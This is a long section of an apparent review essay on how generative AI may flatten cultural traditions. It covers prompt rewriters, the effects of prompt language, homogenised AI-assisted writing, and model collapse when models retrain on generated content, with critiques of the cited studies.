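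Results for India changed little partly because the image models already drew clichés, bindis and dhotis, from the original prompts. The rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Removing it would leave the bindis and dhotis in place.

A smaller test on Switzerland separated the effect of rewriting from that of translation. Translating the prompts into German, French or Italian changed the pictures, but the words that distinguished them were ones like "billboard" and "stovetop". Rewriting added "fondue" and "lederhosen". "Lederhosen" was also among the most distinctive words Imagen 4's rewriter added for Switzerland in both French and Italian. A rewriter could therefore cause mistakes like the Bavarian lederhosen that only one Swiss evaluator noticed in *Back to the Communities*.

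Even an image model without a separate rewriter may contain a language model. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) studied systems, including FLUX.2, that use one to interpret the prompt under built-in instructions. Removing those instructions weakened the association with gender in the embeddings of neutral prompts such as "A botanist", which are computed before the image is generated. A bias that remains without the rewriter could therefore still come from language processing. This doesn't undermine the comparison by Urman and colleagues, since FLUX.2 handled both kinds of prompt in the same way.

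Outsiders can run such tests only if companies cooperate. Google Cloud lets developers switch off the rewriter for Imagen 4, but returns the rewritten text only when the original prompt has fewer than 30 words. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system, but it stopped returning rewritten prompts around March 2026.

### When the language changes the picture

The language of a prompt can affect the image even when the meaning stays the same. *SoS* ("Surface over Semantics"; Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher, 2026) tested this on seven image models with prompts such as "A photo of a German person". The prompts covered 171 national and cultural identities, and native speakers translated them from English into 13 other languages.

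For each picture, with embedding *e*, the score compares two similarities:

SoS = cos(identity average, e) − cos(language average, e)

The identity average is the mean embedding of all pictures of one identity, such as Germans, across all prompt languages. The language average is the mean embedding of all pictures from prompts in one language, such as Finnish, across all identities. Suppose a picture of a German requested in Finnish has a similarity of 0.60 to the identity average and 0.65 to the language average. Its score is 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05, so it looks more like a typical picture from a Finnish prompt than a typical picture of a German.

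Six of the seven models had negative averages, the lowest being −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests. AltDiffusion, which was trained on nine languages, averaged 0.05, but it too followed the language more than the meaning for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which were not among the nine. Holtermann and colleagues suggest that models default to imagery associated with a language when they haven't learned to understand it.

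Their main finding is that all but one model had a "strong" surface tendency in at least two languages. But they define "strong" as the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so about 25 of the 98 combinations had to qualify. This definition shows where the effect is concentrated but not how serious it is. More reassuringly, the score agreed with the majority judgement of three human annotators 79% of the time for languages other than English.

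The study mainly tested pictures of people, with a smaller test on houses. Pictures from prompts in European languages tended to be darker than those from Chinese and Hindi prompts. Requesting the same kind of painting in two languages might therefore produce different palettes, though nobody has tested this with a named artistic tradition.

Newer work suggests that the prompt's language has a smaller effect. Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, tested six newer systems and found that switching from English to Chinese never reversed the social values their pictures conveyed, such as individualism. Naming a country changed the pictures more. *Where Culture Fades* (2025) reports that prompts in other languages often produce culturally neutral or English-influenced pictures, while explicit phrases such as "traditional Chinese clothing" reliably bring out cultural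 content. These studies measure different things, but a model that can process a language may respond to a prompt in it as it would to the English equivalent.

A rewriter can also translate the prompt. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, so any effect of Finnish or Hindi could reach the image only through the rewriter's choice of English words. Earlier evidence that language models write less specific stories in Indian languages therefore can't predict what these image systems will do. The translation could keep a local term such as "wycinanka kurpiowska" or reduce it to "Polish paper art".

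### Easier to tell apart, but less varied

If a rewriter adds snow to Finnish scenes and pyramids to Egyptian ones, a judge will find the two countries easier to tell apart. Suppose that without rewriting, each country's pictures fall into eight equally common and completely distinct types, four of which the countries share. A judge who guesses on the shared types sorts 75% of the pictures correctly. After rewriting, each country has only two types, again equally common, and none are shared. The judge now sorts every picture correctly, but each country's Vendi score has fallen from 8 to 2, so researchers who measured only separability would see an improvement and miss the loss of variety.

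There is good evidence that detailed prompts narrow the range of pictures. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) gave four image models the first sentence, the first three sentences or the whole of a long prompt, and made six pictures each time. In every model, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, fell as the prompt grew longer. In one example, even hairstyles and backgrounds that the prompt didn't mention became more alike.

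But each of those sets used one fixed prompt, while a rewriter can produce a different text each time. If *X* is the picture and *C* the rewritten prompt, the total entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(c) H(X | c) + I(X; C)

The first term is the average variety among pictures from the same rewritten prompt, and added detail tends to lower it. The second term, the mutual information, is the variety due to differences between the rewritten prompts. Rewriting reduces overall variety if the first term falls by more than the second adds. *DiverseVAR* (2025) found that rewriting slightly increased the diversity of pictures for the same request, but could increase it less when the prompt was already detailed.

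The effect on a tradition therefore depends on how much the rewritten prompts vary. Google's two Van Gogh prompts barely differ, and the lists from WORLDVIEW suggest that rewriters often reuse the same few symbols for a country. However, Urman and colleagues analysed only one picture per prompt and did not measure variety within each country, so a loss of variety is likely but unproven.

Rewriting may also make close neighbours harder to tell apart. Nine of the ten most distinctive words that DALL-E 3's rewriter added for Finland, with prompts in Finnish, also appear in its list for Sweden. Similarly, a rewriter with one stock description of Polish papercutting could make Kurpie and Łowicz cut-outs hard to tell from each other, though both would be easy to distinguish from papel picado.

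## What changes when people create with AI

The audits in earlier sections mostly studied what a model produces from a fixed prompt. People who work with a model decide what to ask for, discard much of the output and rewrite some of the rest. A model with little variety in its output might therefore do less damage than that output suggests. It could also do more damage if people copy its patterns into work they would otherwise have done themselves.

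*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. On most exercises a single chatbot did at least as well as the average person, but the chatbots' answers resembled one another more than the people's did. This fits the mode collapse described earlier. Because the chatbots worked alone, the experiment doesn't show how much of the sameness remains when a person is doing the writing.

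### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the question of flattening. The 118 participants, 60 in India and 58 in the United States, had each lived in one country all their lives. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

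Fifty-three of the 118 participants wrote unaided. The other 65 saw autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is now several generations old. They could press Tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing to ignore it. The first food the model suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

The researchers computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of pairs of essays on the same topic. The table gives the rise in similarity as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Each row compares the pairs it describes with pairs in which neither writer had suggestions.

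| Pairs of essays | Rise in similarity (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Two Indians, both with suggestions | 0.26 |
| Two Americans, both with suggestions | 0.33 |
| An Indian and an American, both with suggestions | 0.44 |
| An Indian with suggestions and an American without | 0.22 |
| An American with suggestions and an Indian without | 0.12 |

Average similarity between the two countries rose from 0.48 to 0.54. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.44 means that a randomly chosen assisted pair is more alike than a randomly chosen unassisted pair about 62% of the time.

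The evidence about direction is in the last two rows, where suggestions moved Indian writing toward ordinary American writing more than they moved American writing toward ordinary Indian writing. The difference is plausible but small, and Agarwal and colleagues don't report a test of whether 0.22 and 0.12 differ. Their significance tests treat every pair of essays as a separate observation. The 118 participants supply 6,960 pairs across the two countries, and each essay appears in 24 to 36 of them, so the results look more certain than they are.

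Indian participants also relied on the tool more, with suggestions supplying 53% of the text in their essays compared with 42% for Americans. This could explain part of the asymmetry. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this reliance is itself a cultural difference, so analyses shouldn't adjust for it. Not adjusting is reasonable for predicting what the tool does in practice, but it makes the model's own bias harder to isolate.

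An essay that loses detail may move closer to many kinds of writing at once, so Indian essays that move closer to American ones have not necessarily become more American in character. One unaided participant described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi, light earthen lamps and honour cows. An assisted participant wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth", which would suit almost any festival. Unaided essays from a third country, such as Nigeria, would help show whether Indian writing had moved toward American writing in particular. The paper also overstates the loss. It says details such as firecrackers were missing from the assisted essays, but the assisted essay quoted here mentions diyas and fireworks.

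The emails are the best evidence that the suggestions changed style as well as subject, because writing them gave people little reason to name national dishes or festivals. A classifier identified the writer's country for 82.9% of unaided emails but only 60% of assisted ones. Guessing "India" every time would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails. Across all four tasks, accuracy fell from 90.6% to 83.5%. The assisted emails were clearly harder to tell apart by country, but they were requests for leave, which are full of stock phrases and are weak evidence about literature.

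Participants resisted many of the model's suggestions, accepting only 12% of them, and no Indian participant wrote about the first public figure the model proposed. Of the 24 Indian participants who wrote without suggestions, 13 chose an Indian figure, compared with 16 of the 36 who had suggestions, a difference that could easily be chance. People seem to have mostly kept their subjects but given up some of their own ways of describing them.

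The claim that Indians had to correct the model more often has less support. They changed or deleted an accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. Agarwal and colleagues call this difference highly significant, but they tested it by treating 100 random resamplings of the same tasks as independent data. The four-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about six points.

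### Better stories that are more alike

An earlier experiment established the pattern that much of this research tests, in which individual works improve while the whole set becomes more uniform. In Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4, another old model, for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Six hundred readers, who did not know which writers had help, rated the stories' novelty 5.4% higher with one idea available and 8.1% higher with five than when people worked alone.

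Stories by writers with access to AI ideas were also closer to the average story in their group, by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 with five, on a 100-point scale. Doshi and Hauser describe these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories. That range depends on the two most extreme stories, so the percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect. They compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from the ideas but readers get less varied stories.

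*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), a meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer, gives a better estimate by combining 61 effects from 19 studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of *d* = 0.334, which publication bias does not explain. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen similarity score from the AI-assisted group would exceed one from the unaided group about 59% of the time.

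The size of the effect is unsettled. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) estimated that the diversity of ideas fell by 0.86 on nearly the same scale, equivalent to about 73%, compared with De Rooij and Biskjaer's 59%. De Rooij and Biskjaer could include newer studies because their search ran to early 2026, and the choice of tasks and measures probably matters too. Both analyses found a loss of diversity, but either average could be badly wrong for a particular kind of work.

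Task type explains some of the variation. According to Dolan, the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. De Rooij and Biskjaer found it weaker for very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip, and found no strong evidence that it differed between those tasks, writing and visual art. The effect may not be as strong for work within a tradition, even though that work is also constrained. The conventions of a Kurpie cut-out are different from a problem with a few obvious solutions, and a maker who knows them well may have less use for the model's first idea.

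The effect also appeared outside the laboratory, when essays and artworks from before and after the tools became common were compared, and it appeared in later tasks that people did without AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat both results as tentative because few studies cover them. One large comparison, *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, found that personal statements by 372,793 college applicants became more varied on the surface while their ideas became more alike. The essay questions and other factors may also have changed over the same period.

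How people divide the work with the model also affects how varied the results are. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026), 285 students wrote one story unaided and another with ChatGPT 3.5, which was very old by the time of publication. One group could only approve or reject what the model planned and wrote. A second group planned the stories and let the model draft them, and a third worked with it throughout. The first group's stories were the least varied in genre and meaning, although all three groups took about the same time.

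The students in the first group were told not to add their own ideas, so their stories are close to what the model would write alone. The experiment suggests that a poet who starts with a plan will lose less variety than someone who requests a Sangam poem and accepts the result. But only Agarwal and colleagues tested which style the works moved toward. The other researchers measured only whether works became more alike.

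### Six million image prompts

The largest study of people who use image generators is *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* by De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025). It analysed more than six million prompts, dated October 2023 to April 2024, from CivitAI, a site where people share generated images and modified versions of Stable Diffusion.

The wording of prompts converged sharply toward the end. The effective number of words (the Hill number of order 1 for vocabulary) fell from about 3,500 in early 2024 to below 2,000 in April. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also shortened prompts to 20 words and counted those that shared at least 16 as near-duplicates. Near-duplicates made up 68% to 73% of prompts before February and more than 83% in April.

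They then calculated Vendi scores for monthly samples of 30,000 images. Visual diversity generally rose until February and fell afterwards, along with the diversity of the wording. Across months and user groups, the correlation between the Vendi score and the effective number of words was 0.52. There were millions of prompts, but most of the reported p-values imply only 28 data points, which would be seven months for each of three user groups and for all users combined. Neighbouring months are not independent, and two quantities that both fall over the same few months will correlate even if neither affects the other.

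A new model could have caused both declines. Pony Diffusion XL came out in January 2024. Its developers trained it largely on anime and cartoon images, and its users add standard quality tags such as "score_9" to their prompts. Such tags were absent before February and appeared in about 40% of that month's prompts. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić suggest that the tags reduced the variety of wording, but the model's style could also have made the pictures more alike.

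The users and their interests changed too. The number of people posting each month grew from 8,320 to 21,129. The earlier paper *Patterns of Creativity* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2024) reports that the share of content rated above PG-13 rose from 55% to 73% over the same months. A site with more sexual images of women would probably have more uniform prompts and pictures even if users didn't copy each other's wording.

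Comparing prompts directly helps only a little. Groups of prompts with more words in common produced more similar images, with a correlation of 0.33, but a generator that follows instructions should behave that way. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, researchers could run the October and April prompts through both an older model and Pony Diffusion. For example, if the October prompts had a Vendi score of 40 with the older model and 30 with Pony Diffusion, and the April prompts scored 36 and 27, then changing the model would reduce diversity by 25% and changing the prompts would reduce it by 10%.

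The study also can't show what happened to any artistic tradition. The most common prompts were for portraits, often of blonde women, and the analysis left out the 3% of prompts not in English. People who never resubmitted a prompt made up 39% of users but wrote only 3% of the distinct prompts. In samples of equal size, they used a wider vocabulary than other users. A rare style could survive among such users while the site's overall diversity fell.

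### Whether culture resists

The opposing view is that culture has withstood homogenising pressures before. In a summary of the debate that draws on Nature's *Bland new world* (2026), the journalist Liu Xia (2026, *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化*, "Is AI homogenising culture and cognition?") cites Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento. Acerbi points out that under globalisation some large-scale measures, such as the number of languages, have declined, but new cultures keep emerging on a smaller scale. Liu adds that people want to be distinctive, especially when others might mistake their work for a machine's, and that a growing number now avoid words and sentence patterns associated with AI.

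Dot painting supports part of this argument, since contact with a much larger culture led the Papunya painters to develop a new local style. But dots later came to represent Aboriginal art in general, including the art of peoples such as the Ngunnawal, who don't paint with dots.

New cultures also can't replace particular old ones. If ten online art movements appear while Kurpie papercutting dies out, the world has more styles but has still lost that tradition. Acerbi's example of languages shows that both can happen at once. So the argument is a good reason to doubt that all culture will become uniform, but a weaker reason to expect any given minority tradition to survive.

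The desire to be distinctive also has limits, because people can avoid a word they recognise as typical of AI but are less likely to notice that their account of Diwali has lost its rituals. The college essays suggest that ideas can be more uniform even when the wording is varied. However, most of the experiments lasted a session or two, which gave people little time to tire of a style and react against it.

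To test the argument, researchers would need to follow the same artists and writers for years, in both minority and majority traditions. They would need works from before 2022 to establish how each tradition was already changing, and a record of the stages at which each person used AI. They should also collect rejected drafts, since people's choices about what to publish affect which works reach the public and later training sets.

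Suppose the effective number of designs falls from 20 to 14 among weavers who adopt AI and from 20 to 18 among those who don't. If the two groups would otherwise have changed alike, AI accounts for four of the six lost designs. That assumption is doubtful when weavers choose whether to use AI, because those who adopt it may already be more interested in selling to outsiders. The comparison would be fairer if a tool became available in one language a year before another. Researchers would also have to track the non-users, who might copy AI designs they see at market or deliberately move away from them.

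If Acerbi is right about resilience both within and across traditions, variety should fall at first and then recover, or new forms should appear that practitioners accept as their own. If flattening continues instead, works should drift further toward a majority style each year, and experts should find it harder to tell neighbouring traditions apart.

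## Generated content as training data

Many AI-generated pictures and texts end up online, where developers collect training data. A generator that draws a tradition rarely or inaccurately can therefore pass its errors on to later generators. The worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models tend to lose rare content first. How serious this is depends on why the rare content disappears and how much original work stays in the training data.

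### Loss by chance and loss by bias

A style can disappear by chance alone. If a model produces a style 1% of the time and its successor trains on 100 of its outputs, the probability that none of them shows the style is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In that case, the successor never learns the style, and neither does any later model trained only on the successor's outputs. The style's expected share of the sample is still 1%, because samples with two or more examples offset those with none.

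Repeatedly training models on generated content is likely to eliminate a rare style. If a style starts at 1% of the training data, and each model learns the proportions exactly and produces 100 outputs to train the next, the style disappears within ten rounds more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases its share averages about 6%, so the average across all cases stays at 1%.

The risk that a style disappears from a training set by chance depends on the expected number of examples, not on its share of the set. A style with one expected example will be missing about 37% of the time, whether the set has 100 images or a billion. With ten expected examples, the probability falls to about 1 in 22,000. Random loss therefore mainly threatens traditions with a handful of images online, or fine distinctions such as one village's designs.

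If every model repeats the same bias against a minority style, the style's share shrinks even when samples are large. Suppose each model slightly favours other styles, so that the odds of the minority style shrink by a fifth every round. A 5% share means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. After ten rounds the odds are 0.0526 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.0057, a share of about 0.6%. Preference tuning and aesthetic filtering could both cause this kind of bias.

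### How much original work preserves

Real training sets usually mix generated and original work. Suppose 20% of each round's data is original work in which the style still has its 5% share, and the other 80% comes from the previous, biased model. If the style has a share *s* of the training data in one round, its share in the next is

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.8s/(1 − 0.2s)

where the last fraction is the style's share after its odds shrink by a fifth. The share stops changing at about 0.028. The style therefore survives at 2.8% of the training data, little more than half its former share, and at about 2.3% of the model's outputs. Other mixtures give these results:

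| Original work in each round | Where a 5% style settles |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 2.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 70% | 4.6% |

Keeping old work is less effective at preserving the style's share than adding new work. If developers start with one batch of original work, add an equal batch of generated work every round and discard nothing, the same bias leaves the style with a 3.3% share after ten rounds. Its share would be 0.6% if each batch replaced the last. But by then the original batch is only an eleventh of the data, and its proportion keeps shrinking, so the style's share falls to about 2.2% after 100 rounds and continues to fall.

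### Replacement and accumulation

The founding studies, now mainly of historical interest, examined the harshest case, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) restate a result that they credit to Ilia Shumailov and colleagues' 2024 paper in Nature. The "model" here is a bell curve fitted to *n* numbers. The researcher draws *n* new numbers from the curve, fits a new curve to those and repeats.

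Each fit is slightly wrong, and the errors compound. The variance, which measures the curve's width, eventually shrinks to zero in almost every run, but its average over all possible runs never changes because a few runs end up with enormous variances. The curve loses its width by chance, just as a style can lose its share. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues studied similar loops in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024) and worked out conditions under which fresh real data would keep them stable.

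Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers can avoid collapse by adding generated data to the real data instead of replacing it. For the bell curve, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues later calculated how much of the original variance then remains on average, if each round adds *n* numbers:

remaining share = sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

For *n* = 100 this is 98%, and even for *n* = 10 it is 84%. Accumulation works because the batch added in round *t* is about 1/*t* of the data. The damage from its random error is proportional to 1/*t*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. This argument covers only random errors, because errors that always point in the same direction don't cancel out. That is why the share of the 5% style in the earlier example kept falling.

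Some of the disagreement is about words. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, summarise a 2025 paper in which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues complained that researchers use "model collapse" for several different things. The definitions fall into three types:

- The model gets steadily worse at fitting the original data.
- The distribution of outputs changes shape, for example by losing its rarest content.
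- Additional training data becomes less useful.

Schaeffer and colleagues think the most dramatic failures are often an artefact of replacing all the data, but they accept that rare content would be at risk. These positions are compatible because a model could lose a style that makes up 1% of the data and still fit the other 99% well. Keeping average error under control therefore does not show that a minority tradition survives.

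The third definition could matter to traditions with few recorded works. In one simple theoretical model that Jarvis and colleagues describe, cutting a model's error to a tenth takes ten times as much data if all of it is real, but 100 times as much if 10% is synthetic. A community that has photographed 500 textiles may struggle to photograph 5,000, let alone 50,000. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical model may be pessimistic.

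### Choosing which outputs to keep

Developers can also filter generated data and train only on the best of it. This should slow collapse if the filter selects good work of every kind. Qiao and colleagues modelled a filter that selects only some kinds. Each round generates many candidates, keeps those closest to a fixed ideal and adds them to the existing data. They prove that the variance still shrinks to zero, even though the model keeps all earlier data. It falls at least as fast as some negative power of the number of rounds, *t*. The share of the 5% style in the accumulation example falls similarly, roughly in proportion to *t*^(−0.2).

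They also ran simulations, including one with groups of unequal size. This is the closest of their tests to a mixture of majority and minority styles. The table shows the smallest group's share after 200 rounds:

| Items added per round | Accumulation | Accumulation with biased selection | Replacement | Replacement with biased selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 300 | 21% | 17% | 11% | 0% |
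| 500 | 24% | 16% | 21% | 1% |

The results show both kinds of loss. Under replacement without selection, the smallest group disappeared with samples of 100 but kept 21% with samples of 500, as expected if chance is the cause. With biased selection, larger samples made almost no difference.

Accumulation protected the group fairly well by this measure, even with biased selection. But the overall spread of the data fell to 7–14% of its original level, so the groups must have moved much closer together. A tradition in this position would still be present but much harder to tell from the majority style.

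Tests on images gave mixed results. Qiao and colleagues split real photographs unevenly among ten parties, and each selection method used these partial collections to decide which generated pictures to keep. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, three standard methods had a recall of 0.35 to 0.47 after ten rounds, compared with 0.48 for random choice. On celebrity faces, however, the same methods scored 0.46 to 0.51 and random choice only 0.28. On a third dataset, they matched random choice or did slightly better.

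Filtering with a partial reference is not always worse than not filtering. Qiao and colleagues suggest that results were better for faces because faces share so much structure that even a biased selection keeps their basic features. A pool containing many artistic traditions would probably be more like CIFAR-10, since its works have less in common.

The researchers had hospitals and banks in mind, which can't pool their private records, but the problem also applies to art. A filter whose examples of Polish papercutting all came from Łowicz could reject a good Kurpie cut-out as a mistake. A small test with the language model Llama 2 is consistent with this concern. When the filter favoured texts resembling technology news, the model did worse on other topics than with random selection.

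### Bias between groups

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) was an early paper arguing that retraining harms minorities in particular. Jarvis and colleagues say it uses experiments on tightly controlled datasets to argue that retraining systematically removes underrepresented communities.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether retraining a model on its own output strengthens gender stereotypes. They first trained a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 English biographies of people in 28 professions. In each of five rounds, they then had the model generate new biographies and trained it on them. The model either continued the openings of real biographies or imitated three real examples. In some runs the researchers kept training the same model, and in others they restarted from an earlier version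 each round.

To measure bias, they had the model choose each person's profession from two options and compared its accuracy for men and women in the same profession. The table gives the typical gap in percentage points:

| Training text | At the start | Highest | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 13.2 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| Continuations, same model throughout | 13.2 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
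| Continuations, restarted each round | 13.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Imitations, same model throughout | 13.2 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| Imitations, restarted each round | 13.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

The gap widened in all four versions with generated text but not with human text, which is good evidence that retraining on generated text can strengthen an existing association. In the version with the largest overall increase, the model's advantage in recognising female nurses grew from 9 points to 43. The same process might strengthen the link between "Aboriginal art" and dots, although the experiment tested only gender and occupation.

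In one version, the gap returned almost to its starting level. By then, that model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had fallen to about the level of guessing. The gap may have narrowed because the model was getting worse for everyone.

Proskurina and colleagues also conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. The gap did widen in the first round, when MMLU scores had barely changed. But their other evidence is weak. They note that the model became better at predicting its training text, but that text was increasingly its own output, which is easier for it to predict. MMLU scores later fell from 42% to 32% in the version with the largest final gap, but they also fell to 35% in the version trained on human-written biographies. Most of the decline therefore came from training only on biographies, whether human-written or generated.

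### A category that keeps its size but loses its content

Counting a category's members can hide a loss. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) demonstrated this in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, using small pictures of T-shirts and bags. Bags made up 20% of the real pictures. In each of six rounds, a new generator trained on 72 fresh real pictures and 56 from the previous generator. A classifier then counted the bags in the new generator's output, as well as the "typical" bags, which it recognised at least as confidently as the median real bag.

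In one version, the researchers slightly distorted the generated pictures before reusing them. After six rounds, more than a fifth of the output still counted as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, compared with 82% without the distortion. The distortion turned some T-shirts into pictures that the classifier accepted as bags, and made many typical bags less typical. These two effects offset each other in the total share of bags.

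The same thing could happen to a tradition if inaccurate pictures carry its name. If sellers caption generated Łowicz-style cut-outs "Kurpie", the number of "Kurpie" pictures in the next training set would hold steady or rise while the proportion of accurate ones fell. However, the examples a classifier rates as most typical may be clichés, and losing them could improve how the tradition is represented. A study of art would therefore need people who know the tradition to define what counts as typical.

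The paper's main contribution is a way to predict such losses without running every chain of models. Zhang and colleagues train many models for a single round and record how the number of bags in the training data affects the output. This gives a table *P* of the chances of moving from any number of bags in one round's training data to any number in the next. If μ lists the probabilities of the starting numbers, and *h* lists the chance of failure for a model trained on each number, then

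risk after six rounds = μP⁶h

Failure means that typical bags have fallen below half their original share. With distortion, the method predicted a 34.6% risk of failure and the researchers observed 35.4%. Without distortion, it predicted 10.9% and they observed 8.9%. Across four settings, the method's average error was 3.1 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for a simpler method that assumed each generator copies the proportions in its training data.

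The formula assumes that models respond to their training data in the same way every round. In tests on simpler, two-dimensional data, the formula worked for nine of ten kinds of generator, with average errors of 2.6 to 5.7 points, but the average error was 16.4 points for the tenth, whose outputs drifted further from the real data every round. The picture experiments also used only 128 training images and one pair of categories. Even so, one set of forecasts took 5,694 training runs, so the method would be very expensive for a commercial image generator.

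### The case for worrying about small communities

Jarvis and colleagues make the broadest argument that collapse will be unequal. Their position paper relies mostly on other people's results. They argue that small languages and cultures are already among the rare content that tends to disappear first, and that these communities have the fewest resources to collect more original data.

They also expect generated content to make up a larger proportion of what small communities publish. Generating text is cheap, so how much a community generates may depend on its population, while how much original work it puts online depends on its wealth. They acknowledge that if the proportion is the same everywhere, model collapse might at first be worse for well-resourced languages. Publishing generated work also keeps a community visible in training data but fills that data with a model's version of its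 culture.

The paper's one experiment adds little support. Jarvis and colleagues measured how well GPT-2, a 2019 model trained mostly on English, predicted sentences in several languages. GPT-2 did worse on lower-resource languages such as Albanian. When they added thousands of generated sentences in each language, the texts became easier to predict and the differences between languages shrank. But a model usually predicts generated text more easily than human text, so this could happen without any retraining. Predictability also changed more for Swedish and Polish than for the other languages, although both have much more text online than Albanian.

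They partly recognise a point against their argument. Users often tell a model which language to write in, so its defaults don't fully determine its output. The same applies to art. If enough people ask for Kurpie cut-outs by name, the style could become more common online, whatever the model draws by default. The main danger would then be that the generated cut-outs are inaccurate or too alike, rather than that the style becomes rare.

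The experiments described here used bell curves, photographs, news articles, biographies and pictures of bags. None retrained a generator on works from a named artistic tradition. Jarvis and colleagues observe that most research on collapse uses theoretical models, tightly controlled data or well-resourced settings. Applying these results to papercutting or Sangam poetry assumes that a tradition behaves like a rare category in a small dataset. That assumption is reasonable for predicting whether a tradition still appears in a model's output, but less so for predicting whether the output is faithful to it, because fidelity depends on conventions that a category label doesn't capture.

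A small experiment could test the assumption. Researchers could fine-tune an open image generator on equal numbers of Kurpie and Łowicz cut-outs mixed with a majority style, then retrain it for several rounds on different mixes of original and generated work. After each round, people who know both traditions would rate the outputs and sort them by region. Running the experiment once with accurate captions and once with generic ones would show how much of the loss comes from how the images are labeled.

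### How much generated content is online

Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates that generated content made up roughly 30% of the internet in 2025 and that ChatGPT alone produces about 0.1% of all the words produced worldwide each day. The share depends heavily on what is counted. The first figure is a share of what is online and the second is a share of all the words that people and machines produce, so the two don't conflict. Neither estimate gives a separate figure for images.

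The proportion of generated content in training sets is even less certain. Developers filter what they collect, and few publish the results. Some also add generated data deliberately, as with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

If 30% of every training set were generated and the rest were original, the bias in the earlier example would reduce a 5% style's share only to about 4.6%. That loss is modest, but an average for the whole internet could be very wrong for a small tradition. Suppose there are 100 photographs of real Kurpie cut-outs online and sellers post 900 generated ones under the same name. The number of images labelled as Kurpie cut-outs rises tenfold, but 90% of those available to train the next model come from earlier models.

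Removing generated work before training would help only if detectors were accurate. Jarvis and colleagues warn that automatic filters may discard authentic but unusual language while keeping convincing generated text. An art detector trained mostly on majority styles could likewise discard real work in unfamiliar styles.

### Loops in which nothing is retrained

*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) studied a different kind of feedback. Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from a prompt, and the image-reading model LLaVA described it. The description became the next prompt, and the cycle ran for 100 rounds. The study used 100 starting prompts, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and ran each at seven temperature settings, for 700 runs in all.

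One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents. It moved to people reading in a library, then to a grander library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Most of the change came early, and the amount per round levelled off after about 20 rounds. Hintze and colleagues sorted the 700 endings, which they call "visual elevator music", into 12 motifs, including lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and city streets at night.

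The experiment shows where the outputs of two fixed models drift when each model receives only the other's latest output. Neither model was trained during the loops, so the experiment is not evidence of model collapse, although Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) presents it as part of the answer to what happens when AI trains on its own outputs.

The figure of 12 motifs is also only a rough description, although the printed endings do look repetitive. The method can sort items into any number of groups, and the researchers chose the number beyond which extra groups improved the fit very little. When they analysed each temperature separately, they got between 14 and 20 groups. They argue that the smaller total for all 700 runs shows that the temperatures share the same motifs. Sharing could explain why the total is no higher than 20, but not why it is lower, because a whole set can't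 contain fewer distinct motifs than one of its parts. Some of the groups are also very broad, such as domestic scenes and food.

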